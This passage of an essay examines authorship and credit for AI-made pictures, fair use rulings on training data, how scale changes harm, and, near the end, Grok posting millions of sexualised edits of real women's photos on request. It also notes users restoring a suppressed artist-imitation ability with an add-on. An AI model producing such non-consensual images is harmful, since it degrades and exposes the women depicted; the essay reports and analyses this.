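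The Court left open whether every photograph has an author. It allowed that the company might be right about "the ordinary production of a photograph", but wrote that "we decide nothing" on that question. It also discussed an English case from the year before, *Nottage v. Jackson*. The owners of a London studio had arranged to photograph the visiting Australian cricket team and sent an employee to do it. The English judges held that the employee was the author because he came closest to being the cause of the picture, while the owners had only decided that there should be one. This precedent weakens the claim to authorship of anyone who gets a picture by asking for it.

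### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

In 2022 Jason Allen won first place in the Colorado State Fair's digital art competition with "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", as Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) recounts. He made it with Midjourney, a program that turns a written request, or prompt, into pictures. Midjourney starts from random visual noise and gradually transforms it into an image that suits the prompt, using patterns learned from other pictures.

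The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Allen worked. He entered prompts at least 624 times, and each time Midjourney produced a grid of four candidates. He chose one and used a "variations" feature to get four more with a similar style and composition. Once he had an image he was satisfied with, he enlarged it, corrected flaws in Photoshop and enlarged it again with another AI program.

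Allen applied to register the copyright in September 2022, naming himself as sole author and not mentioning AI. The Office learned about Midjourney from the publicity and asked for his prompts. He refused, but said they covered such things as the subject, tone, colours, composition and historical style. He said disclosing them might be like explaining a magic trick, which then "seems far less impressive". The Office offered to consider registering his own changes if he added a brief statement excluding the Midjourney image. He wanted copyright in the whole picture, so the Office refused registration in December 2022 and again, on reconsideration, in June and September 2023, according to the law firm McBrayer.

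The Office denied that Allen was the author of the image that Midjourney gave him, though it never disputed that the picture was creative. It compared him to a collector who commissions a painting, gives the artist general directions and looks at several attempts before accepting one. As evidence, it cited how loosely Midjourney's pictures follow prompts. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green owl-shaped pitchers that differed in shape, shade and eye colour. A request for a happy white bunny with low ears produced several with high ears, one with an ear missing and at least one that looked unhappy. Midjourney's own documentation warned that a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a picture with a cake.

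Allen sued in September 2024 and moved for judgment in August 2025. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) reports that his motion relied heavily on *Sarony*, in which the Court called Sarony the author even though he had used a machine and human assistants. The law requires only a "spark of creativity", and Allen argued that his hundreds of revisions easily supplied it. He accused the Office of trying to police artists' methods. He also argued that accidents have always been part of art, citing a 1951 case in which judges suggested that an engraver whose hand slipped at a clap of thunder could adopt the result as his own. The Office replied that the slip would at least be the engraver's, whereas nearly everything in Allen's image came from random noise and Midjourney's model.

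Allen's best point was about Sarony's assistants. He cited a law review article claiming that they staged the scene and operated the camera. The Office dismissed this as irrelevant because the Court had not considered it. That may be enough in law, but it doesn't settle who deserves the credit. Sarony deserves the praise for the portrait if he gave instructions as specific as where to put Wilde's elbow, even if an assistant pressed the shutter. If he only said "make him look languid" and the assistants did the rest, they deserve most of the praise.

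McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026 because both sides had finished their written arguments. In July, Romano Law wrote that Allen was still asking the court to overturn the refusal.

### A picture with no author

Unlike Allen, Stephen Thaler named his AI system, the "Creativity Machine", as the author of the picture he applied to register. In 2025, a federal appeals court upheld the refusal to register it, holding that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being" (Dunning, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Thaler v. Perlmutter Further Confirms Human Authorship Required for Copyright Protection*). The court relied on the wording of the Copyright Act, under which protection usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and some of the author's rights can pass to a widow or children. These provisions make little sense for a machine. On March 2,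 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*).

*Thaler* doesn't decide Allen's case, because Allen says that he is the author. Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* points out that the ruling left open how much a person must contribute. If Allen also loses, the Midjourney image will have no author. Credit doesn't have to go to anybody, since a shell on a beach can be beautiful without anyone deserving credit for it. (Allen conceded in his motion that picking up a shell may not make it yours.) But people who argue about credit often assume that if the user doesn't deserve it, the program must. The artists whose work Midjourney's developers used to train it may also have a claim, but theirs is a separate complaint about learning a style.

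In January 2025, after Allen sued but before he filed his motion, the Copyright Office published a report on the copyrightability of AI-generated work. It concluded that prompts alone, with the technology then generally available, didn't give users enough control over the output to count as its authors. But using AI "to assist rather than stand in for human creativity" does not affect copyright protection, and by then the Office had registered hundreds of works that included AI-generated material. For one of these, the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, Kristina Kashtanova received copyright in the text she wrote and in the arrangement of the pictures on the page, but not in the individual pictures, which came from Midjourney.

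### Control over the result

The principle behind these decisions is that people authored the features of a work that their own choices determined. The test is whether a feature would have been different, in the way they wanted, if they had chosen differently. The draperies in Sarony's photograph pass this test because the photograph would have shown a plain wall if he had preferred one.

This principle applies to people as well as machines. The Copyright Office cites a builder who gave a draughtsman a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings. An appeals court held that he was not an author. In another case, a man assembled a set of maps and directed a printing firm in detail as it made a composite. He could be the author, because the printers only carried out his instructions. Other people did the manual work in both cases, and authorship depended on how much they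 had to decide for themselves. The Office treats Midjourney as it would treat a person doing the same job. It can therefore accept a version of the tool-neutrality argument and still reject Allen's claim, because it thinks he has chosen the wrong comparison for Midjourney.

Suppose a woman wants a picture of a harbour at dusk with one red boat.

If she paints it, she determines nearly everything, down to the individual waves. Some paint may run in a way she didn't plan, but she can leave the drip or scrape it off.

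If she photographs the boat, she chooses where to stand, when to press the shutter and how dark to make the sky, but not the boat's shape. Courts make a similar distinction. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures*, a photographer's copyright in a picture of a father carrying his daughter didn't cover their pose, their clothes or the church behind them. Sarony could claim more because he had arranged what was in front of the camera.

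A Photoshop filter can make a photographer's picture look like a watercolour. The composition is still hers, while the look of the brushstrokes is mostly the work of whoever designed the filter. Since the filter treats every photograph the same way, she can learn what it does and choose it for that effect. An AI program that reinterprets the photograph is less predictable. JD Supra's *Copyright Office Rejects Application for AI-Generated Work Based on a Photograph* reports that in 2023 the Copyright Office refused to register a picture that the photographer Ankit Sahni had made with AI, although the input included a copyrightable work. Whatever the right legal result, a photographer still deserves credit for a composition that survives such a conversion.

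Someone using generative fill marks a patch of empty water and asks the program to put a red boat there. She has chosen to add a boat and decided its size and position, but not its rigging. If the picture works mainly because of where the boat is, she deserves a good deal of credit.

If she only types "harbour at dusk with one red boat", thousands of very different pictures would satisfy her request. She deserves credit for the idea, but it is a slight one.

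Cases with many rounds of selection, like Allen's, are the hardest to classify. The Office argued that he could only accept or reject each image as a whole, and that there was no sign that his first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the last. Effort alone isn't control. Someone who buys 624 lottery tickets goes to more trouble than someone who buys one, but doesn't determine the winning number. Still, the Office's account seems a little too simple. The variations feature made new images from one Allen had picked, and his earlier prompts presumably affected how he wrote the last one.

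Picking the best of 2,496 unrelated pictures (624 grids of four) conveys about as much information as answering 11 yes-or-no questions, since 2<sup>11</sup> is 2,048. But if each grid consisted of variations on the previous choice, each new choice would convey as much as two more answers, for a total of up to 1,248. Dog breeders change the shape of an animal through this kind of repeated selection, without designing individual dogs. Allen's method was somewhere in between, and by his own account he revised the prompts far more than he made variations on images he had chosen. Without the prompts and the rejected pictures, nobody else can tell how much he steered the result rather than waiting for a good one.

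The order of these methods isn't fixed. A tourist who holds a camera over a crowd and presses the button controls less of the picture than someone who spends an afternoon with generative fill. The tool limits how much control a person can have, and within those limits the credit due depends on what the person does.

### What the camera precedent proves

Photography shows that a picture produced by a machine can have an author, and the Copyright Office agrees with Allen about that. But Sarony won by pointing to how he had arranged the pose, the draperies and the light. Allen hasn't claimed that he specified the number of people in his picture, the colours of their dresses or the position of the light sources, and he withheld the prompts that might have shown that he did. To rely on *Sarony*, he would have to prove that he made comparable choices.

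Allen could fairly complain about a double standard, since hardly anyone demands evidence of "original intellectual conceptions" from a person who takes a holiday snapshot. If people who take snapshots count as authors, consistency might require us to say the same of people who write short prompts. It might equally require us to be stricter about snapshots, whose authorship the Court in 1884 was careful not to endorse. The comparison helps Allen only if his picture is like a snapshot, and he wants praise for more than a snapshot.

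The camera also shows that people can regain control that a new machine at first seems to take away. Baudelaire saw the camera as a device that copied nature, but photographers turned out to have many decisions to make. Something similar is happening with AI. The Office's lawyers noted that the case doesn't concern newer models, from early 2025 onwards, that let people edit a picture repeatedly in plain English. Someone who tells the model to move the boat to the left, lower the sail and put the light behind the harbour wall is making the kind of decisions that Sarony made. For that person's picture, the objection to Allen's claim applies at most to the details that the model filled in.

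Praise can also depend on hard work and artistic merit. American courts have rejected the idea that hard work earns a copyright, and the Copyright Office doesn't judge artistic merit. Allen may deserve some admiration for his persistence and his eye, even if he isn't the author of the image. We praise the editor of a good anthology in this way without thinking the editor wrote the poems. Allen's remark about the magic trick suggests he knew viewers were admiring him for something other than his persistence and eye.

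### The same painting with a different story

How much people admire an artist depends on what they believe about the method. Messer (2024), in *Co-creating art with generative artificial intelligence*, showed 278 people the same landscape and told all of them that the artist had painted it in oil. The accounts they read differed in whether she had thought of the idea herself or brainstormed with a chatbot, and in whether she had designed the layout from her imagination or arranged several compositions supplied by an AI tool.

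When AI had helped with the layout, people's average liking for the painting fell from 7.64 to 6.69 out of 10, and their rating of how far it counted as art fell from 8.10 to 6.29. Admiration for the artist fell from 4.57 to 3.63, roughly two thirds of a standard deviation. Using the chatbot for the idea lowered admiration less, from 4.31 to 3.89, and had no significant effect on how much people liked the painting or thought it deserved recognition.

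The chatbot lowered ratings less than the layout tool did, which suggests that participants cared which decisions the artist made herself and weren't simply prejudiced against AI. Similarly, in a second experiment with 116 people, participants thought more highly of AI-assisted work when they read that the artist had trained the program on a selection of his own paintings. In a third experiment, AI lowered ratings less when the pictures were commercial, like stock images, than when the artist meant to create art.

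Still, the results show what people admire and not what artists deserve. Participants also thought that the artist who used AI had made less effort, and effort is a different thing from control. The lower ratings for the painting itself are harder to defend than the lower admiration for the artist, because the hills and the sky were identical in every version. One defence is that viewers see a painting partly as a performance, so learning how the artist did it changes what they are judging. That is a reasonable way to look at art, but someone who wants a pleasant landscape above the sofa can ignore it. (A news photograph is different again, since viewers want to know whether the event happened.)

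Participants also rated the artist as somewhat *more* creative when she used AI. Messer had expected this, reasoning that AI was a new way of making art. The experiments date from 2023 or early 2024, so the difference may have shrunk as using AI became ordinary.

### Less credit, but the same blame

People who call AI "just a tool" when they want credit should also accept the blame when something goes wrong. In *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry*, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2023) argue that someone who gets a good result from generative AI with little skill or effort deserves less credit than someone who produced it unaided, but may deserve full blame for a bad result.

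Suppose a publisher asks an image generator for a picture of an edible mushroom and prints it in a field guide. The publisher deserves little praise if the picture is beautiful, but is seriously to blame if it shows a poisonous lookalike and a reader eats one. People earn praise for an achievement only if their own abilities or efforts explain it, but they can be blamed for carelessness if they could and should have prevented the harm. Using the generator removes most of the grounds for praise, but the publisher is still responsible for checking the picture before printing it.

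The same asymmetry can arise without AI. A publisher who hired a human illustrator would deserve little credit for the drawing but would be to blame for printing it unchecked. The illustrator, though, would take the rest of the praise and a share of the blame. With a machine, as *Thaler* suggests, there may be no one to take the rest of the praise. The asymmetry narrows when a user could not have foreseen or detected a mistake, because the user is then less to blame and some of the blame may shift to the toolmaker. It also narrows when a user controls the result closely, because the user then earns credit in the ordinary way.

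Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) tested part of this in *Credit and blame for AI-generated content*, an experiment with about 1,800 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants judged someone who had produced helpful or harmful text without AI, with a standard language model, or with a model trained further on that person's own earlier writing. They generally gave users of the personalised model more credit for good results than they gave users of the standard one. Blame for bad results did not differ significantly between the two models, with a partial exception in China. As the argument predicts, credit rose with the user's own contribution and blame mostly didn't. The credit result also resembles Messer's finding about the artist who trained a program on his own paintings.

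Mathematicians had their own version of the dispute in 2026, after AI systems proved several famous results. Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) that OpenAI signs such papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. The question is difficult partly because anyone who signs a paper both claims credit for the proof and accepts responsibility for mistakes. Someone who only typed in a famous conjecture had no more control over the proof than the woman who asked for a harbour had over the waves. The model may have found every step, but it can't answer for an error as a person or a company can. Computer checking makes errors in the logic much less of a worry, but somebody still has to vouch that the statement the computer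 checked is the theorem mathematicians wanted. A person who gets that wrong can deserve blame without deserving any credit for the proof.

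## Learning a style at machine speed

Greg Rutkowski is a Polish artist who paints dragons, wizards and battles, often for fantasy games. In August 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a free program that makes pictures from prompts. A month later, Melissa Heikkilä reported in MIT Technology Review that Rutkowski's name appeared in about 93,000 prompts on a website that collected them. The names of Picasso and Leonardo da Vinci each appeared in about 2,000 or fewer. Users had found that adding Rutkowski's name made a picture look more like one of his. He told Heikkilä he feared that within a year his own work would be hard to find online among the imitations.

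Painters have always learned by imitating other painters, so it isn't obvious what Rutkowski can complain about. People who defend the developers usually argue like this:

1. A student may study any published picture or book, and imitate its style, without asking whoever made it.
2. A model that trains on pictures or books does the same thing.
3. So a developer may train a model on them without asking.

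This is act equivalence with a human learner in place of the older tool. The premise about students is hard to dispute. Copyright protects particular pictures and texts but not styles, and few people think a student wrongs Rutkowski by practising his kind of dragon. (Selling the result as a Rutkowski would be another matter.)

The premise about models is partly true. During training, a language model predicts the next word of a text, and the program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its next prediction. An image model learns in a similar way to remove noise from captioned pictures, which is how an artist's name in the captions becomes linked to a style. Like a student, the model retains mostly patterns. But the developer has to copy every book or picture used in training, while a student can learn from a borrowed one.

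Even if the learning were identical, the conclusion would not follow, because some of the reasons for letting students learn freely don't apply to companies. Education is good for the student, and nobody could stop people from being influenced by what they read. Each student also adds only one writer, working at human speed. The developer is more like a school that copied whole libraries and had a single graduate, who then wrote for millions of customers at once for a few cents each.

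### Two rulings in one week

In June 2025, two federal judges in northern California disagreed about the comparison with students. Their cases concerned fair use, the American doctrine that excuses some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Copying for a new purpose, which lawyers call "transformative", is more likely to be fair.

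In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic for training Claude on their books. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in his *Order on Fair Use* that Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate sites and had also bought printed books, torn off the bindings and scanned the pages. Alsup judged these acts separately. He found that training on the books and scanning the purchased ones were both fair use, but he refused to excuse the pirated copies Anthropic kept in a permanent library.

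The authors complained that Claude would produce a flood of books competing with theirs, not that it gave users copies of them. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, a summary of the case, Alsup did not accept this as a relevant market harm. He wrote that they might as well complain that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works". Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* notes that this fits a 1992 appeals court decision, *Sega v. Accolade*. Accolade had copied Sega's code to learn how to make compatible video games, and the court treated the new games as the sort of creative growth copyright exists to encourage.

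Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Meta had first tried to buy licences, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on them. But publishers often did not hold the rights for AI training, and some never replied, so Meta used pirated collections.

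Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* sets out three ways he considered that it might harm the market for the authors' books. First, users might get the books from Llama for free, but Meta's expert, using a method designed to extract memorised text, could get no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of them. Second, Meta's copying might deprive the authors of licence fees for AI training, but Chhabria held that they had no right to monopolise that market. Third, Llama might help people produce so many competing books that the originals would sell fewer copies, even if none of the new books copied them. Chhabria called this market dilution.

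Chhabria found dilution far more promising, and in discussing it he rejected the schoolchildren comparison. He wrote that teaching children is "not remotely like" making a product that lets one person generate "countless competing works with a minuscule fraction of the time and creativity", as quoted in Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors Revenge*. He thought the harm would vary with the kind of book. Machine-written mysteries probably wouldn't hurt Agatha Christie's sales, but they might keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed.

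Meta still won, even though the judge took the flood of competing books seriously. According to Mass Law Blog, the authors had not mentioned dilution in their complaint and had offered hardly any evidence of it, while Meta produced data showing that Llama's release had not affected their sales. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) understood the ruling to mean that any meaningful evidence of dilution would have taken the authors to trial. The judge in Anthropic's case dismissed the dilution argument, but Anthropic still faced a trial over piracy.

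Chhabria made the stronger argument about schoolchildren. It concerns what people can do with a model after training, so it doesn't depend on any theory of how models learn. The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* adds, on behalf of copyright owners, that models can memorise and reproduce works, but that objection is weak against Llama if 50 words was the most anyone could extract.

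Dilution is harder to use against the copying itself. Chhabria said the authors would have had to answer a question about counterfactual impact, namely how the market would look if developers could *not* copy their books. If a model trained only on licensed text and out-of-copyright books could write passable romance novels, romance writers would face almost the same flood of competing books whether or not Meta had copied theirs, and their real complaint would be about cheap novel-writing machines. Rutkowski is in a stronger position, because a model can hardly learn to paint like him without his pictures or other people's imitations of them.

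Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) objects to the whole theory. The group, which represents authors who want their work to circulate widely, argues that earlier Supreme Court rulings count only substitutes for the original as market harm. It adds that nobody could isolate one model's effect on one author's sales, and that a judge who thought like Chhabria might have banned public libraries. The group is right that proof is difficult, but its library comparison is less convincing, because a library lends the author's own book, usually after paying for it, and doesn't produce competing books.

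### Piracy, headnotes and cases still open

Alsup allowed the authors in *Bartz* to sue on behalf of a class, covering nearly 7 million works according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the settlement won approval in July 2026 and calls it a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. That description is misleading, because Alsup had already held that the training was lawful and the remaining claims concerned piracy. On his reasoning, a company that bought one copy of each book and scanned it would owe the authors nothing more, however many novels its model produced.

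The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* asked Chhabria in June 2026 for permission to appeal, pointing out that judges had already disagreed about the question (Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*). His ruling covered only those thirteen authors. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) notes that it also left for later their claim that Meta had distributed books to others while downloading them.

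On September 29, 2026, Ross Intelligence lost the first case in which an American appeals court ruled on AI training. Ross had built a search engine for lawyers to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Its contractors wrote practice questions for its AI using Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries by Westlaw's editors of the legal points in a court opinion. The court found that Ross had unlawfully copied 2,243 of the headnotes.

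Ross argued that its customers never saw a headnote. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, explains that this didn't persuade the judges because both companies used headnotes for the same ultimate purpose, helping lawyers find relevant law. Ross could have written its questions from some ten million court opinions that were free to use, but it chose the headnotes because they were easier. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. It called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". A rival publisher whose human staff had copied the headnotes to build an index would presumably have lost too. The court in effect applied act equivalence, to Ross's disadvantage.

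Ross's program only returned passages from existing opinions, so the ruling doesn't settle what happens when a model writes something new. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) makes the same distinction. Mills describes a broader holding, that training isn't fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. Brinsa, in a more detailed account, says Ross lost on market harm because it was building a substitute for Westlaw. In New York, Judge Sidney Stein has fair use motions before him in a group of cases against OpenAI. The Copyright Alliance (2026) filed a brief for the copyright owners in those cases in October. Williams (2026) reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that American courts had not settled the question as of November 5.

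### Harms that add up

Chhabria's phrase "countless competing works" suggests that scale matters but doesn't explain why. Scale could matter for at least three reasons, and they lead to different conclusions about who has done something wrong.

In the additive version, many small harms make a large one, so *n* acts that each do harm *h* do a total harm of *nh*. Suppose that one in a thousand of the 93,000 prompts with Rutkowski's name replaced a commission he would otherwise have received. (I invented this rate, and the true one may be close to zero.) He would have lost 93 commissions, a serious loss for an illustrator, although each prompt accounted for only a thousandth of a commission on average.

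Scale multiplies benefits too. Each of those prompts presumably also gave somebody a dragon. If an act does good *b* as well as harm *h*, the total effect of *n* such acts is

*n*(*b* − *h*)

and whether this is positive or negative doesn't depend on *n*. Adding up can make a harmful practice more harmful, but it can't turn a beneficial one into a harmful one. Someone who uses the additive version therefore has to show first that the single act does more harm than good. That is easy for the undressing pictures that Grok made, or for a criminal attack that an AI runs against many companies, but much harder for a picture of a dragon.

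The total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Thousands of people benefited from imitating Rutkowski, and only he lost by it. If they gained more than he lost, they could in principle have paid him and still come out ahead, so the size of the benefit is a reason to share it with him rather than ignore him.

The additive version doesn't change the assessment of a single act. A user who makes one dragon for a game at home has done what a teenager with a sketchbook does, and the existence of 92,999 other pictures doesn't change that. It does change the assessment of a person who publishes 5,000 imitations, because that person is responsible for all of them. It matters most for the toolmaker. Nearly all the consequences followed from Stability AI's single decision to release a program that could imitate living artists. A developer who expects ten million users can't assess such a decision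 by looking at one of them. The total also matters to legislators, although they have to include private uses like the dragon in it.

### Harm past a threshold

In the threshold version, a practice can be harmless, or even good, up to a certain amount and harmful beyond it. Dilution probably works this way. A few hundred extra mysteries a year give readers more choice, but beyond some number, readers can no longer find the good ones and new writers give up.

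Suppose an illustrator gets 50 commissions a year, each from a different client, and needs 30 to stay in business. If 20 clients switch to an image generator, she earns less but carries on. If one more switches, she closes her studio, and the other 29 lose an illustrator they were happy with. When enough clients switch, a benefit can become a harm, which couldn't happen if the effects of each switch simply added up.

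A client may reply that he did nothing worse than the clients who switched before him, and that his choice would have been harmless if they had stayed. This is the objection that no single user's act is worse because others do the same. It is mostly right, but it doesn't show that his choice counts for nothing, since he usually can't know whether he is the twenty-first. If he thinks any number of the other 49 clients is equally likely to switch, there is a 1 in 50 chance that exactly 20 of them will and that his own choice will close the studio. A small chance of doing something serious is a reason to hesitate, though one that a much better or cheaper picture might outweigh. If he already knows that 40 others have left, he has no such reason at all. (He might stay out of loyalty, but that isn't because of what his leaving would cause.)

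Nobody normally owes an illustrator a commission, either. Her clients could have switched to a cheaper human competitor without wronging her, even if that closed her studio. Her complaint, if she has one, is that the developer used her pictures to build a model that competes with her. Chhabria raised this point at the hearing when he asked Meta's lawyers how the company could destroy the market for people's work with a product made from that work and not even pay for a licence.

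So the threshold version, like the additive one, mainly concerns the toolmaker and the rule. Users can't see how close they are to the threshold, but a company that runs an image generator on its own computers can count how often its customers ask for a particular artist, and refuse those requests or pay the artist. Stability AI had less control because it had given its model away. James Vincent reported in The Verge that the next version, in November 2022, was worse at imitating particular artists, which annoyed some users. By the following summer, according to Decrypt, users had made and shared an add-on that brought Rutkowski's style back. Determined imitators will get around such limits, but there are usually too few of them to cross a threshold without the casual imitators.

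Authors Alliance doubts that human artists are heading for such a threshold. It points out that computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997, yet professional chess has grown more popular. But people watch chess to see humans compete, while a publisher who needs a dragon for a book cover only wants the picture. The comparison is therefore much more encouraging for artists whose admirers care who made the picture than for those who do anonymous commercial work.

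### Permissions that relied on cost

The costliness version starts from an old rule that permitted an act, rather than from an amount of harm. On this view, people could accept the rule only because the act was too difficult to do often. When the act becomes easy, the permission needs a new justification, even if each act is exactly the same as before.

The clearest illustration is *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which police attached a GPS device to a suspected drug dealer's car in Washington and tracked it for 28 days without a valid warrant. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1983 that police could use a radio beeper to follow a car on public roads, because drivers there reveal their movements to anyone who looks. In *Jones*, all nine justices held that the police had carried out a search. The majority relied on the physical intrusion of attaching the device.

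Justice Samuel Alito, joined by three other justices, gave a different reason. He wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following someone for weeks was "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", so people could reasonably expect the police not to do it for most offences.

In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014), Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani estimated that following a suspect secretly with five cars costs about $275 an hour. Tracking a beeper costs between $105 and $113 an hour, because officers still have to stay within range. A GPS device used for 28 days costs about 36 cents an hour, and getting a phone's location from the phone company could cost as little as 4 cents an hour. Over 28 days, the cars would cost about $185,000 and the GPS device about $240. The beeper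 that the Court had allowed in 1983 made pursuit only about two and a half times cheaper, while the GPS device in *Jones* made it more than 700 times cheaper.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court adopted much of Alito's reasoning. Investigators had obtained 127 days of location records for a robbery suspect's phone, covering nearly 13,000 locations, without a warrant. The Court ruled five to four that they had needed one. Chief Justice John Roberts quoted Alito's remark about cost and called phone tracking "remarkably easy, cheap, and efficient" compared with older methods. Alito dissented, arguing that ordering a company to hand over its own records was not a search. He had already written in *Jones* that legislatures might be better placed than courts to deal with rapid technical change.

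A contrast pair shows what the falling price changes. Suppose that police track one woman for four weeks with five cars and another with a GPS device, and end up with identical lists of everywhere each has been. Both lose the same privacy, so the cheapness of the device doesn't make the second case worse. Alito allowed for something like this when he left open whether long tracking might be acceptable for extraordinary offences, where the police might have been willing to pay for it before. The costliness version therefore doesn't bear on the single act. (The length of the tracking does. A day of someone's movements reveals an errand, while a month reveals her doctor, her church and her lover. That is a threshold within one act, whatever the tracking costs.)

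The price matters for the rule because a permission that used to cover a few suspects now covers anyone an officer is curious about. Bankston and Soltani suggested that a new method should raise constitutional concerns if it is at least ten times cheaper than the one it replaces. This is a sensible warning sign, but it can't be the whole test. E-mail cut the cost of sending a letter by far more than that, and although many countries passed laws on bulk advertising by e-mail, hardly anyone concluded that people should need permission to write to each other. Before changing a rule, one has to ask whether people accepted it because the act was expensive or for some other reason.

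For artistic style, the answer is mixed. If the first Impressionist had owned the look of Impressionism, the others would have had to stop painting or pay him. That is an equally good reason to leave styles free whether imitation takes seconds or years. In this respect, the freedom to imitate differs from the freedom to follow a car. But the difficulty of imitation also protected artists. Anyone who could paint like Rutkowski had to train for years, and would then have charged something like his prices. He never needed a right to his style, because so few people could use it to compete with him.

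The costliness version thus gives a reason to reconsider the rule for machines, but not to ban imitation. After *Carpenter*, officers could still follow a suspect by car, but they needed a warrant for phone location records covering a long period. A comparable rule for pictures might leave human imitators alone and require a company to get a living artist's consent before selling pictures made using that artist's name. The fact that no such rule exists yet doesn't entirely excuse toolmakers. A developer who knows that a product removes the only protection some people had has reason to limit it or at least to warn them. Still, the criticism of a developer who does neither is weaker than it would be if the product were known to cause serious harm in total.

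### Earlier floods

Printing and photography flooded markets too, and few people now wish someone had stopped them. Printers put copyists out of work, and by the 1850s photographers were taking most of the miniature portrait painters' customers. Authors Alliance worries that if dilution counts as harm, people could challenge almost any new technology on that ground. This is a good objection to banning a technology for making competition easier.

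But people also changed the rules in response to both inventions. Copyright is largely a response to cheap copying. When a scribe needed months to copy a book, authors had little to gain from a right to forbid copying. In England they got that right by statute only in 1710, after printing had made unauthorised copies a business. In 1890, more than a century before *Jones*, the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis made the costliness version of the argument when they called for a legal right to privacy, partly because of new cameras. As long as a portrait required a sitting, they wrote, the agreement between sitter and photographer could protect the sitter, but it couldn't protect someone from a stranger who photographed them unnoticed.

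The miniature painters got no such protection, and it's hard to say they deserved it. The photographers who took their customers hadn't used their miniatures. An author whose book a printer reprinted without permission had a better claim, because the printer was selling the author's own work. Training a model is somewhere between these cases. The developer needs the work, as the printer did, but like the photographer, it usually sells something that contains none of it. A writer whose novel was one of millions in the training data, and could have been left out without harming the model, is closer to the miniature painter. An artist whose name customers type to get pictures like his is closer to the author whose book was reprinted. The developer who profits from those requests has good reason to pay him even where the law doesn't require it.

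## Grok and the undressing of real people

The dispute over Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, has mostly been about who is responsible for altered pictures that show real women undressed, not whether making them was wrong. Hardly anyone thinks strangers should be free to make such a picture from a woman's photograph and post it below the original. Her complaint is clearer than that of an artist whose style a machine imitates, because many people think styles should be free for anyone to use.

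Grok has its own account on X. In late December 2025, a user could reply to a woman's photograph with a request like "@grok put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread. DiResta and Szóka (2026) point out in *Grok, 'Censorship,' & the Collapse of Accountability* that the woman would get a notification each time.

Elon Musk's company xAI, which ran both Grok and X, had reason to expect this. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a 404 Media article from May 2025 whose headline said that Grok would undress women in public on X. In August, consumer groups asked for an investigation of Grok's "Spicy" mode. Winters (2026), of the Consumer Federation of America, cited that request when he blamed the later flood of pictures on "foreseeable and purposeful choices" by people at the company.

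X offered users the new editing feature on December 29. Two days later, Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reports that Grok then posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Musk's post probably contributed to this fourteenfold increase, but it came so soon after the launch that nobody can say how much.

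On January 8, X began allowing only paying users to make images through Grok's account, which greatly reduced the number of images made there. On January 14, it announced that nobody could use the account to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. People could still make sexual images in private on Grok's separate app and website.

### How many pictures

The best-known estimate is that Grok made three million sexualised images in 11 days. It comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, which took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted between December 29 and January 8. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the counts. The CCDH classed 12,995 images in the sample as sexualised, and 101 of these as probably showing children. It then assumed that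 all the images had the same proportions as the sample:

12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000

Because the sample is so large, sampling error in the first figure would rarely exceed about 1%. The second figure is based on only 101 images, so given sampling error alone, the true number could easily be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

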